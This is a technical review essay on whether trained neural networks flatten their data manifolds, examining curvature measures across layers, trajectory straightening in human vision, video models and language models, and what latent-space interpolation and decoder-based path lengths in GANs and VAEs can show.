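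A test that uses short straight lines could therefore give the wrong answer for a network that unfolds its data perfectly. Suppose the data lie on an arc of a circle of radius 1, and a network converts each point of the plane to its angle and its distance from the centre. The arc becomes a straight segment, because all its points are at distance 1. But a straight line that touches the arc becomes a curve, because its distance from the centre grows on both sides of the point of contact. At that point, the arc's curvature falls from 1 to 0, but the line's rises from 0 to 1, so the test would indicate that the network had added curvature. Conversely, a purely linear network would score zero in every layer, even though it cannot straighten a curved manifold.

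This may explain the mixup result. Mixup trains the whole network to map the average of two photographs to the average of their labels, which encourages it to be linear between photographs. A more linear network bends flat patches less, so it scores as flatter. Manifold mixup mostly encourages linearity between a hidden layer and the output, so it has less of this effect on the earlier layers. On this reading, mixup makes the network bend the input less, but there is no sign that it removes curvature the data already had.

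The size of the ten patterns also matters. VGG and ResNet models use ReLUs, so up to the final outputs they are linear within each of many small regions of pixel space, with creases between them. If all the near-copies of a photograph fall within one region, they stay exactly flat. Any curvature the method measures comes from creases, and the number of creases the near-copies span depends on how far apart they are.

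The measurements still suggest that trained classifiers bend small flat patches around each photograph, as expected from the folding that Keup and Helias describe. But the measurements don't establish whether the data manifold itself gets flatter.

### The scale of each layer

Curvature has units of one over length, so doubling every activation in a layer halves the curvature of the data manifold there without changing its shape. Kaufman and Azencot do not mention putting the layers on a common scale before comparing them.

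The number of units in a layer can have a large effect on curvature. If the units in two layers have activations of similar size, distances grow with the square root of the number of units. A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 numbers and a ten-class classifier has ten outputs, so going from one to the other would shrink distances by a factor of 17.5 and raise the curvature of any bent manifold by the same factor. The last step alone, from a hidden layer of 512 units to the ten outputs, would raise it by a factor of about 7.

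Scale cannot explain the whole curvature profile. Shrinking a flat patch leaves it flat, so at least some of the curvature must come from the network's nonlinear functions. The number of units alone cannot explain the final rise either, because the untrained networks lack it. But training also changes the size of the activations, so the final rise could come partly from bending and partly from shrinking. Scale could also contribute to the correlation between curvature and generalization, since networks that generalize well may differ from the others in the scale of their last layers.

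One remedy is to multiply the curvature in each layer by a typical distance in that layer, which gives a number without units. The result depends on which distance is used. When a class collapses without changing shape, its curvature times the distance between classes rises, but its curvature times the size of the class stays the same. Unfolding concerns the manifold's shape, so the size of the class is the better distance to use. The total turning that Poole and colleagues used doesn't require choosing a distance, at least for curves.

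### Language models

Studies of language models use "curvature" for several things. In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026), it is the angle by which the path of activations turns from one token to the next within a single layer. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026), it describes the path of a single word from layer to layer. Both differ from the curvature of the manifold that a layer's activations form. For example, a network that rotated all its data a little in every layer would give each word a curved path through the layers without changing the shape of the manifold.

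*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) estimated the curvature of the manifold itself in every layer of the language models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using 50,000 activations per layer. The estimated curvature rose through the early layers and then levelled off, while the estimated intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

They used two estimators. One takes the 30 nearest neighbours of an activation, fits a plane to them by principal component analysis, and records the share of the variance outside the plane. It then does the same with 200 neighbours. If the manifold is curved, this share should be larger for the larger neighbourhood, so the estimator uses the increase to measure curvature. The other estimator compares the directions of the planes at neighbouring points. Both depend only on shares of variance and on angles, so multiplying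 all the activations by a constant does not change them. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.98 across layers.

Zaher and colleagues also related curvature to the error of sparse autoencoders, a common tool for interpreting language models. These autoencoders approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Enlarging the dictionary reduced the error more slowly in layers with higher estimated curvature, and curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in the 9B model. On artificial manifolds, the autoencoders reconstructed flat data almost perfectly and generally did worse as curvature increased. So the curvature estimates probably reflect a real property of the activations.

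But the first estimator may be measuring dimension as well as curvature, because it can report curvature in a flat region of high dimension. Zaher and colleagues set the dimension of the plane with a neighbour-based estimate, and such estimates are too low when the true dimension is high. Suppose activations spread evenly through a flat 100-dimensional region and the estimated dimension is 20. Thirty neighbours cannot vary in more than 30 directions, so the best 20-dimensional plane misses only about 15% of their variance. With 200 neighbours it misses about 57%. The estimator would report a curvature of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the region is flat.

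The second estimator has a similar weakness. In the same flat region, two 20-dimensional planes with unrelated directions would differ by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring points have some neighbours in common, so their planes would differ by less than that, but probably by much more than zero. The agreement between the two estimators is therefore only modestly reassuring. A flat control, like the Gaussian clouds that Ansuini and colleagues used, would show how much of the plateau comes from this effect.

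Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, reports a different pattern in six smaller models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, where the share of local variance outside the fitted plane was about 0.00001 and "broadly stable across layers". However, one plot for the larger models shows what its caption calls "curvature decay relative to layer 1", which suggests at least some decline.

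These figures are less reliable than those for Gemma, because they come from only about 1,800 activations per layer. Mabrok estimates that the dimension of the activations peaks at around 20, and in so many dimensions even nearest neighbours are far apart. If 1,800 points fill a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the point nearest to the centre is typically about 70% of the way to the edge. With 50,000 points it is still almost 60% of the way, so the Gemma estimates are not truly local either.

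At such distances, 0.00001 is suspiciously small for any manifold with noticeable curvature. It could come from using too few neighbours, since 20 points and their centre always fit exactly in a 20-dimensional plane, however curved the manifold is.

Concepts with a known order, such as people's ages, remove the need to search for neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues used averages for ages in one layer. One could compute the same averages in every layer, join them in order, and apply the length ratio used for the cup. Errors in the averages would make the path zigzag and look more curved than it is, so each average would need many prompts. The closest existing evidence across layers comes from Karkada and colleagues, who observed that the months form a more circular arrangement in the later layers of a language model. This is hard to reconcile with steady flattening.

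## Whether sequences become straighter inside networks

One form of the unfolding claim is much easier to test on videos and sentences because their frames and words come in order. Researchers can join the representations of successive frames or words into a path and measure how sharply it turns in each layer, without searching for neighbouring data points. If a network flattens its data, one might expect these paths to get straighter with depth. They do in language models and some video models, but usually not in image classifiers. Even when the paths get straighter, this is weaker evidence for a flat manifold than it seems.

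### The turning angle

Let $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ be the representations of successive frames in one layer, and let $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$ be the step from one to the next. The turning angle is the angle between two successive steps:

$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k \rVert\, \lVert v_{k+1} \rVert}\right)$$

The angle between successive steps is 0 degrees if the path continues straight and 180 degrees if it doubles back. Researchers usually average this angle over the whole sequence. Multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change the angles, so this measure avoids the scale problem that affects other curvature estimates.

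Three frames on the quarter circle from the first section, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, have coordinates (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The steps between them are (−0.29, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.29), so the path turns by 45 degrees. An encoder that maps each frame to its position in degrees gives 0, 45 and 90. Both steps are now +45, so the turning angle is zero.

Straight paths make prediction easy, because one can guess the next frame by repeating the last step. On the circle, repeating the first step from (0.71, 0.71) leads to (0.41, 1.41), which is 0.59 from the true third frame. In the encoded version the guess is exactly right. In general, if the steps have equal length *s* and the path turns by an angle θ, the guess is off by

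$$2s \sin(\theta/2)$$

At 60 degrees the error is as long as the step, so predicting no change would be just as accurate, and at larger angles it would be more accurate.

Measured turning angles can be compared with two baselines. In a high-dimensional space, a random walk has turning angles of about 90 degrees, because each step is unrelated to the last. A series of unrelated random points has turning angles of about 120 degrees, because each step undoes, on average, half of the previous one.

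### Straightening in human vision

In 2019 the neuroscientists Olivier Hénaff, Robbe Goris and Eero Simoncelli proposed that the human visual system straightens natural videos to make them predictable. They could not observe a person's perceptual representation directly, so they inferred its shape from how well people could tell frames apart. In each trial, a viewer saw three frames in quick succession. The middle one matched either the first or the last, and the viewer had to pick the odd one out. The more often viewers correctly distinguished two frames, the farther apart those frames must be in perception.

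Enough of these distances determine the shape of the path. If two successive steps each have length 1, the outer frames are 2 apart on a straight path but 1.41 apart on a path that turns by 90 degrees. Hénaff's team measured every pair of frames in clips of 11 frames, then averaged the curvature over many paths that fitted the answers, because using only the best-fitting path gave biased estimates.

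Across 12 natural clips and 18 viewers, the path was typically 23 degrees straighter in perception than in pixel space. For one viewer and clip, the curvature fell from 99 degrees to 8. If all steps were the same length, guessing the next frame by repeating the last step would then be off by 0.14 step lengths instead of 1.5. The team also tested the method on simulated viewers whose perception had the same curvature as the pixels, and found no straightening.

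Clips that fade from the first frame to the last gave the opposite result. A fade is straight in pixel space, but its middle frames are double exposures. The fades had a median curvature of 53 degrees in perception, compared with 29 for simulated viewers who perceived them as straight. (The simulated figure is above zero because an angle can't be negative, so noisy answers always produce some apparent curvature.) Clips in which only the contrast changed, as when fog comes in, are also straight in pixel space, and they stayed much straighter in perception than the fades.

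We would expect this result from unfolding. Only one straight segment joins two points, so if an encoder keeps different pictures apart and straightens the natural path between two frames, it has to bend the fade between them. The result is also good evidence that the visual system doesn't simply straighten every sequence.

A 2021 follow-up, *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, reports the effect in neural recordings. The experimenters showed the frames in random order and then put the responses back in the film's order, so the neurons could not have produced a smooth path just by blending consecutive frames of the film.

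### Image and video networks

Hénaff's team ran the same clips through AlexNet, which did not straighten the natural ones. Several newer image classifiers all made them more curved. A simple model of the retina and the first stage of visual cortex did straighten them, though less than human viewers did. So a network can become good at recognizing objects without straightening natural sequences, as the separation view would predict. But *Representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (Toosi and Issa, 2022) reports straightening in networks that are robust, meaning that small disturbances to a picture rarely change their output.

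Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen (2025), in *Straightening of Natural Visual Sequences in Video DNNs*, tested 19 networks trained to name the action in a video. On 1,102 three-second clips, eight of the 13 convolutional networks had straighter paths in their late layers than in pixel space. None of the six transformers had paths straighter than in pixel space in any layer. The convolutional networks typically made the paths more curved at first and straightened them only near the end of the network.

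Zonneveld and colleagues attribute the difference to local processing, in which a network combines each frame with its near neighbours in time. Convolutional networks that handled frames separately and then merged the results did not straighten the clips. But blending neighbours straightens almost any sequence, even a series of unrelated random points. Replacing each point with the average of itself and the next reduces the turning angle from 120 degrees to 90. The late layers may therefore be smoothing the clips over time without making the manifold of single frames any flatter. The image classifiers could not have smoothed the clips this way, because they processed one frame at a time.

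Absolute angles vary a lot between models. On a standard set of videos, *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) reports an average of 103 degrees for DINOv2, a widely used image model, and 75 degrees for CroBo, the model it introduces. Only CroBo is below the 90 degrees of a random walk, so its path on average keeps some of its direction from one frame to the next. The angles also depend on the frame rate. Sampling the quarter circle every 10 degrees instead of every 45 shrinks each turn to 10 degrees, although the curve is the same. Comparing angles from different sets of videos therefore makes little sense.

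### The first results in language models

Language models, unlike image classifiers, have to predict what comes next. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, ran 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. At the input, the turning angle averaged about 120 degrees, the same as for unrelated random points. It fell by roughly 10 degrees by the middle layers and, on average, rose again towards the output, where the model has to turn its representation back into a choice of word.

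Training produced the straightening, since an untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change. Among five models with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the larger ones straightened sentences more. More training text also increased straightening, up to about 100 million words. Hosseini and Fedorenko gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens (words or pieces of words) of each sentence and had it generate the next seven. These continuations followed straighter paths than the original human-written ones. The general pattern also appeared in RWKV, a recurrent network, so it doesn't depend on the transformer design.

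They suggest that language models straighten sentences to predict the next state by linear extrapolation. The angles make the simplest version of this, repeating the last step, implausible. At 110 degrees, with equal steps, it misses by 1.6 step lengths, while predicting no change misses by one. GPT-2 XL could still extrapolate within a small part of its activations, but an average over the whole activation wouldn't reveal this.

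Hosseini and Fedorenko mention another explanation: predicting words requires information about the context, which changes slowly. Suppose each activation is the sum of a word-specific part, unrelated to its neighbours, and a context part that drifts like a random walk. The word part alone would give turning angles of 120 degrees and the context part 90, so a mixture would fall in between. The average could therefore drop to 110 degrees without the path having any predictable direction. One of their tests fits this explanation. When they switched off individual components of GPT-2 XL, straightening decreased most when they removed attention in the early layers, which brings in information from earlier words.

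*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that almost no direction persists from one word to the next at the model's predictive layer, and concludes that the model does not use the trajectory for its own processing.

### Longer contexts and worked examples

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on Gemma-2-27B, a newer and much larger model. On 600 passages from stories, straightening was greatest around layers 15 to 25 of 46. Shuffling the words made it much weaker, so it depends on word order.

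They also tested whether the model straightens a sequence as it learns the rules behind it. In a task much like the one Wurgaft and colleagues used, they placed 36 common words on a 6 by 6 grid and gave the model a list of words visited by a random walk. They then measured how straight the model's internal path was over a new five-word walk. With up to 1,024 words of context, the path was straighter than with 64 or fewer, and the model was also much better at identifying which words could come next.

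Over five context lengths, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid next words. But any two quantities that rise steadily with context will correlate over five points, so a harder version of the task is more informative. In that version, each position on a hidden 4 by 4 grid stood for four related words, and the context left out certain pairs of words from neighbouring positions. Paths over these unseen pairs also became straighter with more context, so the model was not just memorizing pairs.

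Results differed for tasks with separate questions and answers. In one, the prompt listed eight countries with their capitals and then asked for another capital. The path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became steadily straighter with each example. The path through the question became less straight after the first example, and the path through the answer hardly changed, even though Hosseini and colleagues counted only prompts that the model answered correctly. On multiple-choice riddles, the path through the answer was less straight after eight examples than with none.

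They conclude that language models use several strategies, only some of which straighten the representation. Straightening seems to occur when a model continues a familiar pattern, such as a formatting template, rather than when it solves a problem.

### Curvature and uncertainty

If the model did extrapolate, it should be less certain of the next word after a sharp turn. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* tests this using entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible next words. Two equally likely words give an entropy of 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, entropy tended to be higher when the path had turned more sharply over the last few words. The correlation was strongest near the layers with the straightest paths, but it peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for only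 around 2% of the variation in entropy.

To test whether curvature affects entropy, the researchers nudged single activations in the middle layers and let the model finish its computation. When they nudged in random directions, or along the main directions of variation in the data, changes in curvature had no reliable relation to changes in entropy. When they kept the nudge within the plane of the last two steps, increasing the curvature reliably increased the entropy. Nudges along the path in late layers of Pythia had the opposite effect, but they also scrambled the model's ranking of possible next words, so that result is hard to interpret.

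The middle-layer result shows that the model is sensitive to these directions, though not necessarily to the angle. Sharpening the last turn requires pushing the current activation back toward earlier words. This makes it more of a blend of different words, which could make the model less certain even if curvature had no effect. In a training test, a small penalty on curvature lowered entropy slightly and left prediction accuracy about the same.

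The ends of sentences do not fit the extrapolation account well. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* reports that the path through a language model briefly straightens at the last word of a sentence, but the model's surprise peaks at the next word.

### Unplanned straightening in LeWorldModel

A world model predicts how a scene will change in response to an action. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an encoder turns each video frame into a representation of 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the next frame's representation from the current one and an action. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a second term that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution. Without the second term, the representations could collapse, meaning that the encoder gives every frame the same one and prediction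 becomes trivial. The prior in Bengio's 2014 proposal also rewarded a simple distribution, but it encouraged collapse instead of preventing it.

On Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the paths became steadily straighter during training, even though nothing in this training rewards straight paths. Maes and colleagues measured straightness "for curiosity", using the cosine of the turning angle, which is 1 for a straight path. They suggest that straightening emerged because the Gaussian term applies to each moment separately and leaves the shape of a path over time unconstrained.

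This is cleaner evidence than the language-model results in one respect, because the encoder processes one frame at a time and so can't straighten a path by blending neighbouring frames. Any straightening has to come from how it maps individual frames, which is what the unfolding hypothesis is about.

LeWorldModel's paths were also much straighter than those of PLDM, an earlier world model whose training includes a penalty for temporal smoothness. The comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because the penalty is the squared distance between successive representations:

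$$\lVert z_t - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

PLDM can lower its smoothness penalty by moving the frames of each video closer together, without straightening their path. Halving every step cuts the penalty to a quarter and leaves every angle unchanged. A straight path with even steps would minimize the penalty if the two ends of the path were fixed, but they are not.

Maes and colleagues think straighter paths help with planning. LeWorldModel solved 96% of the Push-T problems and PLDM solved 78%, but the two models differ in many other ways. The straightness measurements also cover only this task.

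### Straight paths on a curved manifold

The data manifold could be curved even if every natural sequence followed a straight path. Suppose an object's position *x* and the lighting *y* determine each frame, and the network maps the frame to the point (*x*, *y*, *xy*). The frames then form a saddle. A video in which only the object moves or only the light changes follows a straight line, because the other variable is fixed. Every turning angle in these videos is zero, yet the midpoint between two points on the saddle, (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), is (0, 0, 1), which is one unit away from the saddle.

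A video in which *x* and *y* change together would reveal the curvature, because the path along the diagonal *x* = *y* is a parabola. If straight sequences ran through every point of the manifold in every direction, the manifold would have no extrinsic curvature, but natural videos sample only a few of these directions. Even a manifold with no curvature need not be convex, as in the example of the flat paper ring.

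Conversely, sequences on a flat manifold can turn sharply. Away from the edges, a random walk on the 36-word grid task goes straight on a quarter of the time, turns left or right half the time and goes back a quarter of the time. If Gemma arranged the words on a perfectly flat square sheet, the walk's turning angle would therefore average 90 degrees there. A lower average would mean that the representation no longer matched the grid.

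LeWorldModel may combine straight paths with a curved manifold. Five numbers describe a Push-T scene: the agent's two coordinates, the block's two coordinates and the block's angle. If the manifold of these scenes were flat, it would span at most five dimensions. But the Gaussian term pushes the data to vary equally in all 192 dimensions of the feature space, and performance dropped when Maes and colleagues used fewer than about 184. To the extent that the Gaussian term succeeds, the manifold has to bend through many extra dimensions, even if each short video follows a straight path.

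## What a plausible interpolation shows

Turning angles only work for data that come in order. The midpoint test of 2012 needs only two examples. Researchers encode both, decode the point halfway between them, and look at the resulting picture. If the encoded data fill a flat, convex region, the midpoint lies inside that region and should decode to a plausible picture. Researchers usually argue the converse, that a plausible midpoint implies a flat manifold. This inference is much weaker, because the midpoint may look plausible more because of the decoder than because of the shape of the encoded data.

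### Walks through the latent space of a GAN

Researchers soon applied the test to generative adversarial networks (GANs) as well as autoencoders. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN on just over three million photographs of bedrooms. They generated pictures along lines between nine random points in the latent space. Every picture looked like a plausible bedroom, and in one series a room without a window gradually gained a giant window.

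They used these walks mainly to look for memorization. If the generator had only stored its training pictures, we would expect sharp transitions between them. This became a standard check. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) describes it as a common way to show that a model has not memorized its training data, and *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017) repeats the check for digits and faces.

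A smooth walk is evidence against the simplest kind of memorization, in which the generator can output only stored pictures. But the pictures at the two ends of the walk could still be copies, with new pictures only in between. Radford and colleagues did not search the training set for near matches, because shifting a picture slightly is enough to make such a search miss the match. A sharp transition is ambiguous too. Brown and colleagues found that image datasets consist of disconnected manifolds, and a continuous generator must cross the gap between two of them either quickly or through implausible pictures.

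The GAN version of the test has a further problem as evidence for the unfolding hypothesis because it has no encoder. Radford and colleagues drew their codes uniformly from a 100-dimensional cube, which is flat and convex by design. The walk shows that the generator makes plausible bedrooms in the parts of the cube it crosses, but it can't show that a network flattened the data.

### Decoders that make any point plausible

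An autoencoder does have an encoder, but its decoder can produce plausible interpolations even if the encoder has not flattened the data. Suppose the data lie on the quarter circle from the first section, the encoder leaves every point where it is, and the decoder maps each point of the plane to the nearest point on the arc. The midpoint of the two ends, (0.5, 0.5), then decodes to (0.71, 0.71), the middle of the arc. Every other point interpolated between the ends also decodes to a point on the arc, although the encoded data are as curved as before.

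Modern decoders come close to this. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In a diffusion autoencoder, the decoder is a diffusion model that is also guided by the code. Khungurn, Seripanitkarn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality*, explain that the code captures the large-scale structure of a picture, while the random noise determines the fine detail. Realistic skin and hair in a decoded midpoint therefore come largely from the decoder and are little evidence of where the midpoint lies.

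*Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) illustrates how much the generator matters. It averages two of the noise vectors from which a diffusion model starts. Such averages do not follow the noise distribution used in training, but the model still produced natural pictures from them. Comparable models built on variational autoencoders (VAEs) produced worse pictures. (A VAE adds noise to each code during training and pushes the codes as a whole towards a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian.) The paper attributes its better results partly to its diffusion model's tolerance of unusual noise.

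Interpolated points can also decode to plausible pictures if the decoder's output jumps from one class to another along the path. Bengio and colleagues noticed that their second-layer paths almost did this. Lutscher, Stol and el Hassouni (2020), in *Mixing Consistent Deep Clustering*, trained autoencoders to do it. The first half of every path had to decode to something like the first picture, and the second half to something like the second. Every midpoint should then look plausible, but the method was meant to leave sparsely populated space between clusters, which fits the separation view better than the unfolding view.

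### The choice of coordinates

Even with a faithful decoder, a straight line in latent space may not mean anything. Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, points out that a VAE's latent space can be twisted without changing the pictures the model generates. His example rotates every code around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre.

A simple version uses a two-dimensional Gaussian latent space and rotates each code about the origin by 90 × (r − 1) degrees, where r is the code's distance from the origin. The density of this Gaussian depends only on r, so rotating each ring of codes by its own angle leaves the distribution unchanged. If the decoder first undoes the rotation and then works as before, the model generates the same pictures with the same probabilities.

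But the straight lines have changed. The code (1, 0) has radius 1 and stays in place, while (3, 0) has radius 3 and turns by 180 degrees, to (−3, 0). Their midpoint was (2, 0) and is now (−1, 0). The rotation leaves that point in place, so it decodes to the same picture as before. In the old coordinates, the new path runs from (1, 0) through the centre to (−1, 0), then through (0, 2) to (3, 0). If the old path showed a smile widening, the new one might pass through several different faces.

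Both midpoints decode to plausible pictures because the codes fill the middle of the plane in both versions. The swirl does change which picture appears at the midpoint and how smoothly the path gets there. Hauberg concludes that distances and straight-line interpolations in a VAE's latent space are effectively arbitrary. When they work, he attributes it to luck or to unspecified aspects of the model.

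Hauberg's argument shows that matching the data distribution cannot determine the coordinates, but those unspecified aspects may still lead training to favor some coordinates over others. At radius 3, the swirl moves a code 4.7 units sideways for every unit of radius, so the decoder has to learn a function that changes much more sharply. A typical VAE also adds noise in a cloud that is round or stretched along the axes. The swirl would shear these clouds into slanted streaks, which such an encoder cannot produce, so the training objective would usually favor the untwisted version.

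Rotating all codes by the same angle is less of a problem for interpolation, because straight lines stay straight and midpoints stay where they were relative to the data. *DSReg* (2026) shows that no test based only on the distribution of a Gaussian representation can detect such a rotation, even though it can mix up all the variables that the coordinates stood for. A single coordinate therefore can't be read as "the lighting", for example.

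### Midpoints that fail

A midpoint may decode to a bad picture because the data manifold is curved, or because the midpoint's code is too short. A code of 512 independent standard Gaussian numbers has an average squared length of 512, so nearly all codes have a length within 2 of 22.6. Averaging two independent codes halves the variance of each number, which reduces the average squared length to 256. The midpoint's length is therefore near 16, which practically never occurs in training.

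High-dimensional Gaussian codes therefore lie close to a thin spherical shell, and the midpoint of two unrelated codes is deep inside it. *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (2025) checked this on a VAE that encodes pictures of animal faces as 1,024 numbers, and the squared lengths did cluster around 1,024. *Sampling Generative Networks* found weak pictures in the middle of straight paths and proposed following the shell instead, with spherical interpolation:

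$$\mathrm{slerp}(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, x + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, y$$

θ is the angle between the codes *x* and *y*, which is close to 90 degrees for independent codes. Halfway along, both weights are therefore 0.71 instead of 0.5, which brings the length back to about 22.6. According to *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023), straight interpolation shifts the distribution of the codes, while spherical interpolation preserves it as the number of dimensions grows.

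Averaging more than two codes makes the problem worse. *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) reports that plain averages of several codes quickly break down because they are too short. The average of 16 independent codes has a length of only 5.7. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) argues that correcting the length may not be enough. For example, a code of 512 ones has the right length but looks nothing like a random draw.

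The shell comes from the Gaussian prior, which the designer chose, so a bad picture at length 16 is not evidence that the network failed to flatten its data. A good picture on a spherical path is not evidence of flattening either, because that path is an arc. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) interpolates between two scenes in a spherical latent space, reports smooth changes in the scene's predicted depth, and concludes that the latent space is meaningful. That may be right, but the result doesn't show that the data was flattened or made convex, because a sphere is neither flat nor convex.

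The midpoint between two codes loses less length when the pictures are similar. If two codes of equal length are 30 degrees apart, their midpoint is only 3% shorter than they are. So if midpoints decode well for similar pictures and badly for different ones, the lost length alone could explain it. A curved manifold would also produce this pattern, as on the quarter circle. So would a code laid out like a small picture, as in many diffusion models, because averaging two codes with the mouth in different places gives two faint mouths.

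The data may also have a hole. Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues (2025), in *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds*, trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on pictures of a letter A that varied in rotation and size. If the rotations cover a full turn, an encoder that gives different pictures different codes has to arrange those codes in a ring, with rotation varying around it and size across it. Like the paper ring described earlier, this ring is flat but not convex, so a straight line between opposite sides passes through the hole.

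### Measuring length through the decoder

Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, responded to the problem of coordinates by measuring distances in the decoded pictures. Let *J* be the decoder's Jacobian, a table of how fast each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. A small step Δ*z* in latent space changes the picture by about *J*Δ*z*, so the squared size of the change is $\Delta z^\top J^\top J\, \Delta z$. Adding up small steps gives the length of a whole path γ:

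$$\text{Length} = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\gamma_t^\top J^\top J\, \dot\gamma_t}\; dt$$

The matrix $J^\top J$ is called the pullback metric. It works like a map scale that can vary with place and direction.

Suppose one model of the quarter circle stores the angle of each point, from 0 to 90, and another stores the square of the angle, from 0 to 8,100. The value halfway between the stored ends decodes to 45 degrees in the first model and 64 degrees in the second. If distance is measured through the decoder instead, both paths have a length of 1.57 and the halfway point is 45 degrees in both. Hauberg's swirl doesn't change these lengths either, because the decoded pictures are the same.

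In many VAEs, the decoder outputs an average value and an uncertainty for each pixel. Arvanitidis and colleagues added a second term to the metric, which makes a path longer wherever the uncertainty changes quickly. Ordinary networks estimate this uncertainty badly in regions without training data, so the researchers replaced that part of the decoder with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training codes. The shortest paths then tend to stay near the data.

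Between handwritten 0s and 1s, the images along the straight path changed abruptly from one digit to the other, while those along the shortest path changed more smoothly. When k-means was used to cluster the digits 0, 1 and 2, the score rose from 78% with straight-line distances to 94% with shortest-path distances. For 5, 6 and 9, it rose from 65% to 81%. The codes formed a roughly Gaussian cloud with little visible structure, so a latent space can look flat and featureless even though straight-line distances in it are misleading.

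Part of this improvement may come from gaps between the classes, since the uncertainty term lengthens paths that cross them. These gaps would give the new distances an advantage even if each class were flat.

### Nearly flat faces

Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, used the pullback metric without the uncertainty term and got a result more favorable to unfolding. They first tested their method on a saddle-shaped surface, where the shortest path between two distant points was about 35% shorter than the decoded straight line. They then trained VAEs with 32 latent dimensions on photographs of celebrities and of house numbers. For these models, the two paths looked alike and differed much less in length. They conclude that the generated manifolds have "surprisingly little curvature".

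They mean intrinsic curvature, which a rolled-up sheet of paper does not have. Their result suggests that the set of faces has an internal geometry close to that of a flat sheet, though the set may still be bent in pixel space. A network could then unroll it with little stretching. If the VAE had done so, we would expect straight latent lines to be close to shortest paths, as they are. This is better evidence for unfolding than a plausible midpoint, because path lengths don't depend on anyone's judgement of the pictures.

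Some of their supporting evidence is weak because it relies on agreement between scores that are close to chance. They scored how well shortest-path and straight-line distances grouped pictures by labels such as hair colour. The scores were 0.778 and 0.764 respectively for faces, and 0.902 for both on house numbers. The score is 1 minus the share of all squared distances that falls within groups, so distances unrelated to the groups would already score about 0.75 with four equal groups of faces and about 0.90 with ten groups of digits.

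A better check was to try to place 400 faces in ordinary flat space while keeping all the shortest-path distances between them. Any curvature makes an exact placement impossible, and the errors were small.

The decoder's smoothness could also explain part of the result. Hauberg fitted smooth decoders to data on a circle with an empty middle. One type of decoder gave nearly the same output everywhere far from the data, so crossing the middle added almost no length to a path. Another continued in straight lines, which made the learned manifold flat wherever data were missing. In both cases, the shortest paths cut across the middle, and they followed the circle only when the decoder's uncertainty counted towards the length.

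Hartwig and colleagues similarly criticize Shao and colleagues for treating the whole latent space as the manifold, although the codes may fill only part of it. Hartwig and colleagues' method learns where the codes lie by training a network to remove noise added to them. It then looks for the shortest path among points that this network leaves nearly unchanged. Shao and colleagues caution that they tested only one type of network on two datasets.

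### Which distances survive retraining

If latent coordinates are partly arbitrary, retraining the model should change them. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) shows that shortest-path distances measured through the decoder stay the same, provided that both models produce the same distribution of pictures and neither decoder gives the same picture for two different codes. Each path in one latent space then has a counterpart in the other that decodes to the same pictures, so the two decoded paths have the same length. Shortest-path distances are therefore identifiable, meaning that the data determine them. Straight-line latent distances are identifiable only if the generated manifold has zero intrinsic curvature.

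They tested this by training each model 30 times from different starting points and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test pictures each time. Shortest-path distances varied less between runs than straight-line distances, both for three classes of digits and for celebrity faces. The result held for the faces even though an ordinary VAE decoder may not meet the condition about different codes. If these networks had unrolled the data without uneven stretching, the straight-line distances should have been about equally stable, apart from any overall change of scale.

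On the faces, the straight and shortest paths again looked very similar, although their distances differed. Decoded pictures are therefore not a sensitive way to compare the geometry of two paths.

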